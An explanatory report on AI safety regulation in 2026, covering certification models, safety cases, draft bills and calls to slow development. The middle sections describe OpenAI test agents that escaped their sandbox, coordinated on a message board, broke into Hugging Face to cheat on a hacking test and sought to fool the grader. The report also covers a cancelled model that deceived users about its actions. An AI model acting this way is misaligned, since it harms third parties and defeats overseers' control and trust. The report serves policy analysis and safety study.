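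Drug approval is closer to the situation in AI. Nobody can work out from a molecule's structure everything it will do in the body, so regulators rely on trials, first on a few dozen people and eventually on hundreds or thousands. By the same formula, a trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a particular side effect shows only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 will, so regulators keep watching after approval. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A developer can't withdraw an open model this way. Drug approval is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts the typical time at seven to eight years. Although he wants tighter rules on AI, he wants regulators to loosen some rules on medicine by preparing faster routes for drugs that AI helps to design.

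### Who tests frontier models, and for what

Developers do most of the pre-release testing themselves. They set a model hacking tasks, check how much it would help someone make a biological weapon, and look for signs that it deceives its users or evades controls. Good testers run these tests with the safeguards off, to see what the model can do, and again with them on, to see whether they work. The developer usually publishes the results in a document called a system card. Government institutes and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test some models, often for a few weeks and with less access than the developer's staff have.

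The US government's role has grown quickly but haphazardly. In June 2026 it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a model for cybersecurity, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

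In a system like the FAA's, most of this work would fall to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and the next after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish. The same report, published in English as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), describes a request that the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change think it might bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings. In aviation,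 Congress separated the accident investigators from the government department they were likely to criticise.

Musk has suggested that competitors test each other's models before release, according to Mint. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them and to learn about an unreleased product.

#### What a safety case is

Test scores alone don't establish that a model is safe, so some researchers want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

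A safety case for a frontier model can rest on several kinds of claim. The developer might argue that the model can't cause a given catastrophe, for instance because it fails at the biology needed to make a weapon. If the model can, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop a person, or the model itself, from causing the catastrophe. If the safeguards might fail, the remaining argument is that the model would not try. Tests support the first claim best, but it stops holding as models become more capable. Evidence that a model would not try is much weaker, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, which an aircraft wing can't do.

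The main advantage of a safety case is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer and exposes assumptions that a list of test scores can hide. But a developer can write a persuasive case for a dangerous product, so a safety case is of little use without a reviewer who has the time, access and independence to reject it.

### Amodei's proposal

For several years Anthropic mainly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their tests, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have required a lot of pointless work and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here", above all because Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could find security holes.

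He proposed that an outside party test every model above a certain amount of training computation in four areas:

- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over an AI system
- automated research that could speed up any of the others

The government could then block or reverse the release of a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in these areas. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government approves and inspects. Amodei added that AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

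Anthropic (2026) proposed detailed rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its best models, question its staff and publish their own conclusions. To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, perhaps with money from a common industry fund.

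The framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft implies. An airliner cannot fly until the FAA approves it. Anthropic asks for regular outside evaluations and a risk report every six months, but a developer may release a model without first getting a certificate, unless an agency finds a violation and acts. The framework also leaves open how much power that agency should have. One option would let it impose fines or bans directly, and another would make it go to court.

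### The secret review and the draft bill

The government has chosen something much weaker for now. President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order mentions no test for biological weapons or loss of control, and it rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence.

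Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but did not publish it. According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That is a fair description, because any company considering refusing the review knows what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

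Anthropic's next step disappointed many of its allies. On 16 October Politico revealed that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill based on its framework. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could halt it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would also override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

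The draft bill would require the government to convince a judge that a disaster was "imminent", which reverses the burden of proof that makes aircraft certification work. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince the FAA that a crash is extremely improbable. No regulator would certify an airliner design with a 1% chance of a fatal fault, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% chance of catastrophe was not imminent.

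There is a serious argument for involving a judge, though. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write new rules. He added that these are the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so the company had reason to worry. Fast-track court hearings, or a temporary ban that lapses unless a judge confirms it, would guard against this abuse with much less harm to safety. Anthropic had suggested both in June.

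Anthropic soon promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal lobbying, wrote that the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That standard is much closer to the one in Amodei's essay. Cimino also agreed to reconsider the damage thresholds and the rules for evaluators.

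In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that comes closer to certification. Developers would have to submit powerful models to the NSA before release and generally carry out the NSA's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

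| | Amodei's proposal, June | Voluntary review, August | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who tests | A public agency or approved private evaluators | Federal agencies | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | The NSA |
| Dangers that count | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | Hacking | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
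| Who can stop a release | The government, possibly through a court | Nobody, under the review itself | A federal judge | In general, the NSA |

### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

The FAA certifies an aircraft to fly within set limits of speed, altitude and weight. A frontier model has no such limits. The same model may help a pupil with algebra, run a company's accounts and look for security flaws in a bank's software, and nobody can list in advance everything people will ask it to do.

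Amodei avoids part of this difficulty by testing for a few specific disasters instead of for particular uses. Testers can check whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus without knowing what its customers plan to do with it. But these tests don't protect against dangers they don't cover. People also find new abilities in a model after its release, by prompting it better or connecting it to other software, so a certificate would have to expire or testers would have to test the model again.

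The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a deeper objection in their 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property". They argued that whether an output is harmful often depends on the setting, which the model has no information about. When a model is asked for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, because the harmful part is the link that the sender adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, for example in the filters that email services use.

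They are right about fraud and most everyday misuse. Their argument is weaker for the dangers that Amodei listed. A complete recipe for a pandemic virus is dangerous in nearly any setting, and defenses such as email filters can't stop the virus. Certification can also take the setting into account. The FAA approves an aircraft on the assumption that airlines will follow approved procedures for flying and maintaining it, and Anthropic wants evaluators to judge models as the developer deploys them, with the safeguards in place. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, so evaluators would have to judge those models without them.

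### Did aviation need its crashes first?

Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that nobody could have worked out in 1925 how to make transatlantic jets safe, because the turbojet did not exist yet. Safe jets took decades of careful engineering, and he expected the same of AI. The history of aviation supports him in part. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air because metal fatigue had cracked their cabins. The manufacturer had tested a cabin for fatigue, but only after putting it under extra pressure, which had unintentionally strengthened the metal. Investigators found the cause by putting another fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure inside until it split. Regulators then demanded better fatigue tests.

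But the United States began certifying aircraft before there were jets, under a 1926 law that the industry itself had asked for because the public was afraid to fly. When jets came, regulators already had inspectors and the legal power to ground planes. A government can similarly set up an AI testing agency before it knows exactly which tests to use.

LeCun's comparison is also weaker than it was in 2024, because models that can find serious security holes now exist and testers can work on them. An AI catastrophe might also be too large to learn from, unlike the two Comet crashes, which killed 56 people.

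This history also counts against detailed rules. Amodei admits that Anthropic's voluntary safety policy has had the fault he feared early laws would have. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, some that mattered very little took up most of the effort, while the list left out serious risks. The FAA handles this problem by stating how rare a failure must be and letting manufacturers propose how to show that they meet that limit. AI regulators could do the same, but they would first need a reliable way to measure the risk.

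### Who can afford a certificate?

Only a few companies make large airliners, partly because certification is expensive. Accelerationists fear a similar result in AI. David Sacks complained that the lower threshold in Anthropic's draft bill could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

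How much a threshold hurts small companies depends on what it measures. The cost of training keeps falling, so a limit based on computation alone would in time cover many small firms. The version Anthropic published in June also tests revenue and research spending, which would exempt nearly every start-up, while a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator.

Delay hurts small developers more than fees do. A month's wait is harder on a company with one product than on Google, and it matters more in AI than in aviation, where a design can stay in production for decades. Secrecy adds to small developers' disadvantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that, under the August review, much of the industry doesn't know which models the government covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. A published law with fixed deadlines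 would be fairer to small companies than a voluntary system whose terms are known only to invited companies.

### Jensen Huang's objection and the Boeing 737 MAX

Jensen Huang, who considers new AI safety laws unnecessary, argued at a conference in September 2026 that market forces already restrain developers. According to Mint, Mark Zuckerberg added that developers face heavy liability under existing law if their models cause harm.

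Few companies have had stronger incentives of this kind than Boeing, whose business depends on people trusting its aircraft. Yet one of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The market punished Boeing only after the crashes, which cost the company more than $20 billion, plus $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

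Both aircraft crashed because of a program called MCAS. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how it handled. MCAS corrected for this by pushing the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The program relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, even after the pilots had corrected it.

The most important mistake was in the hazard analysis. Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. If it had graded the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor. Boeing had some warning, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

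The FAA missed this largely because it had left much of the checking to Boeing, whose employees approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf under a long-standing arrangement. During development, Boeing raised the amount by which MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA engineers reviewing the aircraft did not know about the change. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

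A regulator delegates work like this because it can't employ enough engineers to check everything. CAISSI, with $10 million a year, would have to rely on AI developers far more than the FAA relied on Boeing. Private evaluators could do the checking instead, but under Anthropic's draft bill the developers could pay them directly. The bill forbids tying the fee to the result, which isn't enough if the developer also chooses the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies rated many worthless bonds as safe. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Anthropic's June framework, would deal with this conflict of interest better.

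An independent regulator alone would not have prevented the second crash. After the first, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Having more than one regulator helped, and an AI model would likewise be safer if several governments had tested it separately.

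Congress tightened the rules in 2020, and the FAA now puts more emphasis on documenting how a system can fail and how long pilots take to respond. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about design changes. AI developers change their models and safeguards much more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have to publish new documentation when it released a "materially more capable" model or materially weakened its safeguards. The developer would be the first to judge what was material.

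## The Hugging Face incident and the calls to slow down in September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, data and code. The attack hurt nobody and did little damage. But less than two months later, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Elon Musk was the only one of them who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

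### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It gave them 898 very hard problems to solve on a system meant to be closed off from the internet. The agents got online anyway, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test.

The attack was an elaborate attempt to cheat, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 198 problems that no OpenAI model had solved before made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Most agents soon got the answers by cheating. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. The program made no such check, and the hacking did not raise their scores.

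Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had told it whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The main one was a research model that the company never planned to release.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied about 1,300 records of what the agents wrote and did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

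The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Some agents refused to take part, writing that the hacking was unethical. One hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. When agents influence one another like this, failures are harder to predict. Engineers' calculations for aircraft assume that parts fail independently, but after one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours.

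METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they agreed to study only how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess the company's safeguards or the quality of its investigation, and most of the evidence on both comes from OpenAI.

### A letter, a resignation and an essay

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives also signed. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

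The employees wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a pause now. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Others were far more afraid. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, estimated a chance of around 40% of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, though he called his numbers very approximate. Both statements appear in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

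Hammond argued that because people needed months to build each new model, researchers had time to study the last one and everyone else had time to prepare. He thought this time would disappear if AI took over the whole research process. He then expected at least one improvement a day of the kind that had taken three to six months. He also extended the trend in release dates in a straight line, which gave roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027. This is weak evidence, since extending the line a little further would give a new model every minute. His point about lost preparation time is stronger and does not depend on that date.

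Some people wanted companies to stop at once. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought it irrational for anyone to work on capabilities at a frontier company. He thought the danger had become so great that each company would do better by stopping even if the others continued, so he denied that they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz did not go that far, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

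In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg to remind them of their companies' promises. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to pause if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta had said in 2025 that they would stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk and they lacked adequate safeguards. Sanders argued that the conditions for stopping had now been met.

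OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing parts of its work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a frontier company publicly slowed work on a model because of the model's hacking ability. The pause in training lasted a little over two weeks. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

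Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later. He had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and might be beyond their control. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

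On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He feared AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control it.

The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm, equally as misaligned as OpenAI's, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast assumes that models will become much better at hacking without becoming much better behaved.

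In 2023 Amodei had seen little use for a pause, but he now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. The time would also let the public debate how to use the technology. To hold companies to a slower pace, he proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then agreements among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments.

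He did not claim that delay was harmless. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But at a conference on 15 September he argued that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value available from existing AI. If so, even a complete freeze would leave them with years of gains from the models they already have. This argument is a good answer to concerns about office productivity, but a weaker one for a patient whose cure depends on a model that nobody has built yet.

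### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

The heads of the four biggest AI companies backed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but they did not all back the same thing. The table draws on their public statements, reported in Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It also includes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who joined them the next day.

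| | What he endorsed | What he did not endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A slower pace, and evaluators with employee-like access to OpenAI | Stopping development, or waiting for a law before acting |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Amodei's essay, in the words "Dario is right", and his own earlier idea that competitors review each other's models | A specific commitment by his own company |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay as the "right path forward", and his own proposal for an industry standards body | A specific cut in Google's pace |
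| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Independent evaluators, and ways to make pacing "more than just talk" | Leaving control of AI to a handful of companies |

Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, had warned in July that AI's abilities were growing faster than researchers' understanding of them, and had proposed a standards body to test frontier models before release. He could therefore welcome Amodei's essay without changing his position or accepting every part of the plan.

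Altman went furthest by promising to admit evaluators. Amodei wanted the government to first exempt AI companies from parts of competition law, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking that law. But Altman said OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation.

OpenAI had already moved in this direction. A few days before the essay appeared, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for compulsory national safety requirements and international rules for deciding when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman also said that safety cases and monitoring had significant costs but were well worth them. He still expected rapid progress, though "slower than it otherwise could be". Such a promise is hard to check because nobody outside OpenAI can observe how fast it would otherwise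 have gone.

### The case against slowing together

On 15 September Zuckerberg published his argument that customer demand would keep AI safe. He stressed that Meta had delayed Muse without first demanding that competitors do the same. He also said that Meta was using a significant majority of its computing power to serve people, not to race towards self-improving AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

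This argument works well for Muse, which Meta sells to people who can stop using it. But OpenAI used the model that led the attack on Hugging Face only for research, so it had no customers, and the victim was another company. Legal liability is a better restraint there, since a company whose agents break into someone else's servers can expect to pay for the damage. Liability may be enough for an attack as small as this one, but not for one on the scale Amodei described.

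Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, spoke at the same conference as Amodei. Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* reports that he has since resigned. At the conference, he said a company should pause if it notices a product is unsafe, and otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety false and saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

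Huang's rule depends on companies noticing in time. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what this meant, and OpenAI soon restarted its hacking tests. It found the agents through a security alert on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs. Huang could reply that OpenAI then stopped, made repairs and resumed work before anyone got hurt, which is a fair defence of his rule for accidents of this size.

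Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, objected to limits negotiated by the companies that already lead the industry. Competition law usually forbids leading firms from agreeing to produce less, because such agreements raise prices and make it harder for newcomers to compete. A cap on capabilities could protect incumbents in the same way, particularly if they also choose how to measure capabilities. The objection is much weaker against admitting outside evaluators, because a company can do that without an agreement with its rivals. It would also be weaker if a legislature set the limits after hearing from small companies.

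President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. His administration had treated AI as dangerous in a narrower sense. In June it had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and Sanders quoted the head of the CIA comparing AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". Someone can consistently believe that AI will help hackers but never wipe out humanity. In the Hugging Face attack, however, no person had directed the agents to attack.

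### The cancelled model

On 28 September, two weeks after Altman promised to slow down, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for how it told users about its work, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always describe its actions accurately. The headline of Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) adds that the model lied and cheated, which is harsher than anything in Jain's statement.

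Both camps can cite the cancellation. It supports Zuckerberg that no law required it, that it came just before a developer conference where OpenAI has often presented new products, and that Jain's complaints are ones a customer might make. But if the Journal is right about deception, a model meant to handle harder tasks without human help was less honest than its predecessor, which fits Amodei's fear of capability improving while alignment does not.

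The decision was also OpenAI's alone. The company had released GPT-6 Astra while warning that the model could at times evade human oversight, and it had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. It may have made the right choice each time, but outsiders could not have forced a different one.

### One company's negligence or a general danger?

There is a lot of evidence that OpenAI was careless. Besides missing the signs in May, it ran the hacking tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software around the model,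 it found that the model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

On this reading, the remedy is better supervision rather than slower progress. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models with access to tools that are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures took weeks to introduce, compared with the year or two that Amodei wants.

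But OpenAI's negligence in failing to stop the agents does not explain why they attacked. They had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. If cheating earns the reward, training reinforces it. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Other frontier companies also use this kind of training. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack.

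According to Sanders's letter, internal reviews at Anthropic and Meta found that their own models had also escaped their control. Amodei described the incidents elsewhere in the industry as similar but less severe. OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting its accident as everybody's problem. Amodei could have benefited from telling customers that his competitor was reckless, but he urged every company to act as if the accident had been its own, which makes his statement more credible than OpenAI's.

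Better safeguards would not have removed the danger altogether, either. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would still leave seven. Even fewer might have joined with less activity to copy, and monitoring might have caught those seven. But a single agent was enough to find the way in for hundreds of others.

Competition may also be behind both explanations. In July OpenAI said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". A company that adds such controls when its competitors don't falls behind, so every company has a reason to postpone them. If that is why OpenAI left its monitors off, the next accident could happen at any of these companies, and a rule that applied to all of them would help. But OpenAI has not given this as the reason. The incident is therefore good evidence that frontier companies can lose control of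 their agents, but much weaker evidence that only an industry-wide slowdown can prevent this.

### Were the calls sincere?

Many accelerationists suspected a commercial motive. The Indian Express reports that David Sacks was among those who quickly questioned Amodei's intentions. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of most competitors, and investors expected both to go public.

A slowdown could protect a company's lead if it binds every competitor, but a leader that slows down alone loses ground. Suppose that one company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If both halve their speed, the rival needs six months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader is still ahead by then. If only the leader halves its speed, the rival catches up in six months. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company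 defending its lead would want that, but so would anyone trying to persuade reluctant competitors to agree.

A company's actions before its rivals have agreed to anything are thus better evidence of its motives. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. This is a concession, since outsiders could report embarrassing incidents, but it does not by itself slow any training. OpenAI interrupted its training, kept its largest run on hold and cancelled a model, at what it called significant cost. It took some of these steps before Amodei's essay, when it could not have known he would call for a slowdown. But it had just suffered the worst accident in the industry, and would have needed to repair its systems whatever it thought about superintelligence.

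Altman's remarks about a share offering are weak evidence that he changed his mind. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman told Fortune that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026). But in June, a month before OpenAI discovered the attack, he had already told staff that the company was leaning towards waiting until 2027. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that the June news sent down the shares of SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, and of the chipmaker Kioxia. Investors evidently did not think delay was good for business, which counts against the idea that companies make such announcements simply to raise their value.

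Musk's support is hard to interpret. He had already asked for a pause in 2023, but he had also once been one of Anthropic's harshest critics, and by September the company was a major customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

Coxon had the least to gain. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares is strong evidence that he believed his own warning, and it shows that the fear of losing control was more than a sales pitch. It is not evidence in favour of the executives, whom he was accusing of recklessness. The motives of the employees who signed the July statement are less clear, because many people at such companies own shares and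 could benefit from a slowdown that preserved their employer's lead.

The executives were most likely both worried and aware of their own interests. Their motives matter most for the parts of a slowdown where outsiders would have to trust a company's word, such as how fast it is developing AI, and much less where an evaluator can look at the training records.

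## Proposals for limiting the pace of development

By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had moved from calling for slower development to proposing ways to limit it. Any limit needs something to measure, someone to check the measurement, and a penalty for companies that exceed the limit. The two companies have published a good deal about measurement and have begun to let outsiders check it, but they have not agreed on a penalty.

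### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei asked every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Access to training matters because some models are never released, including the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

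Amodei's precedent is banking, where American regulators station examiners at the largest banks year-round to read internal documents and question staff. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. Their agencies can also order it to change its practices. Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Even examiners with legal powers sometimes fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had been slow to make it act on them.

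Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, and it has since announced what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that neither company is giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

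In its first results from such access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from published material. But the range is too wide for enforcing a limit. If a law had capped improvement at twice the previous year's pace, METR could not have established whether Anthropic was breaking it.

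Readers also have to take much of the result on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. A government evaluator could do better by passing confidential evidence to a regulator without publishing it, as bank examiners do.

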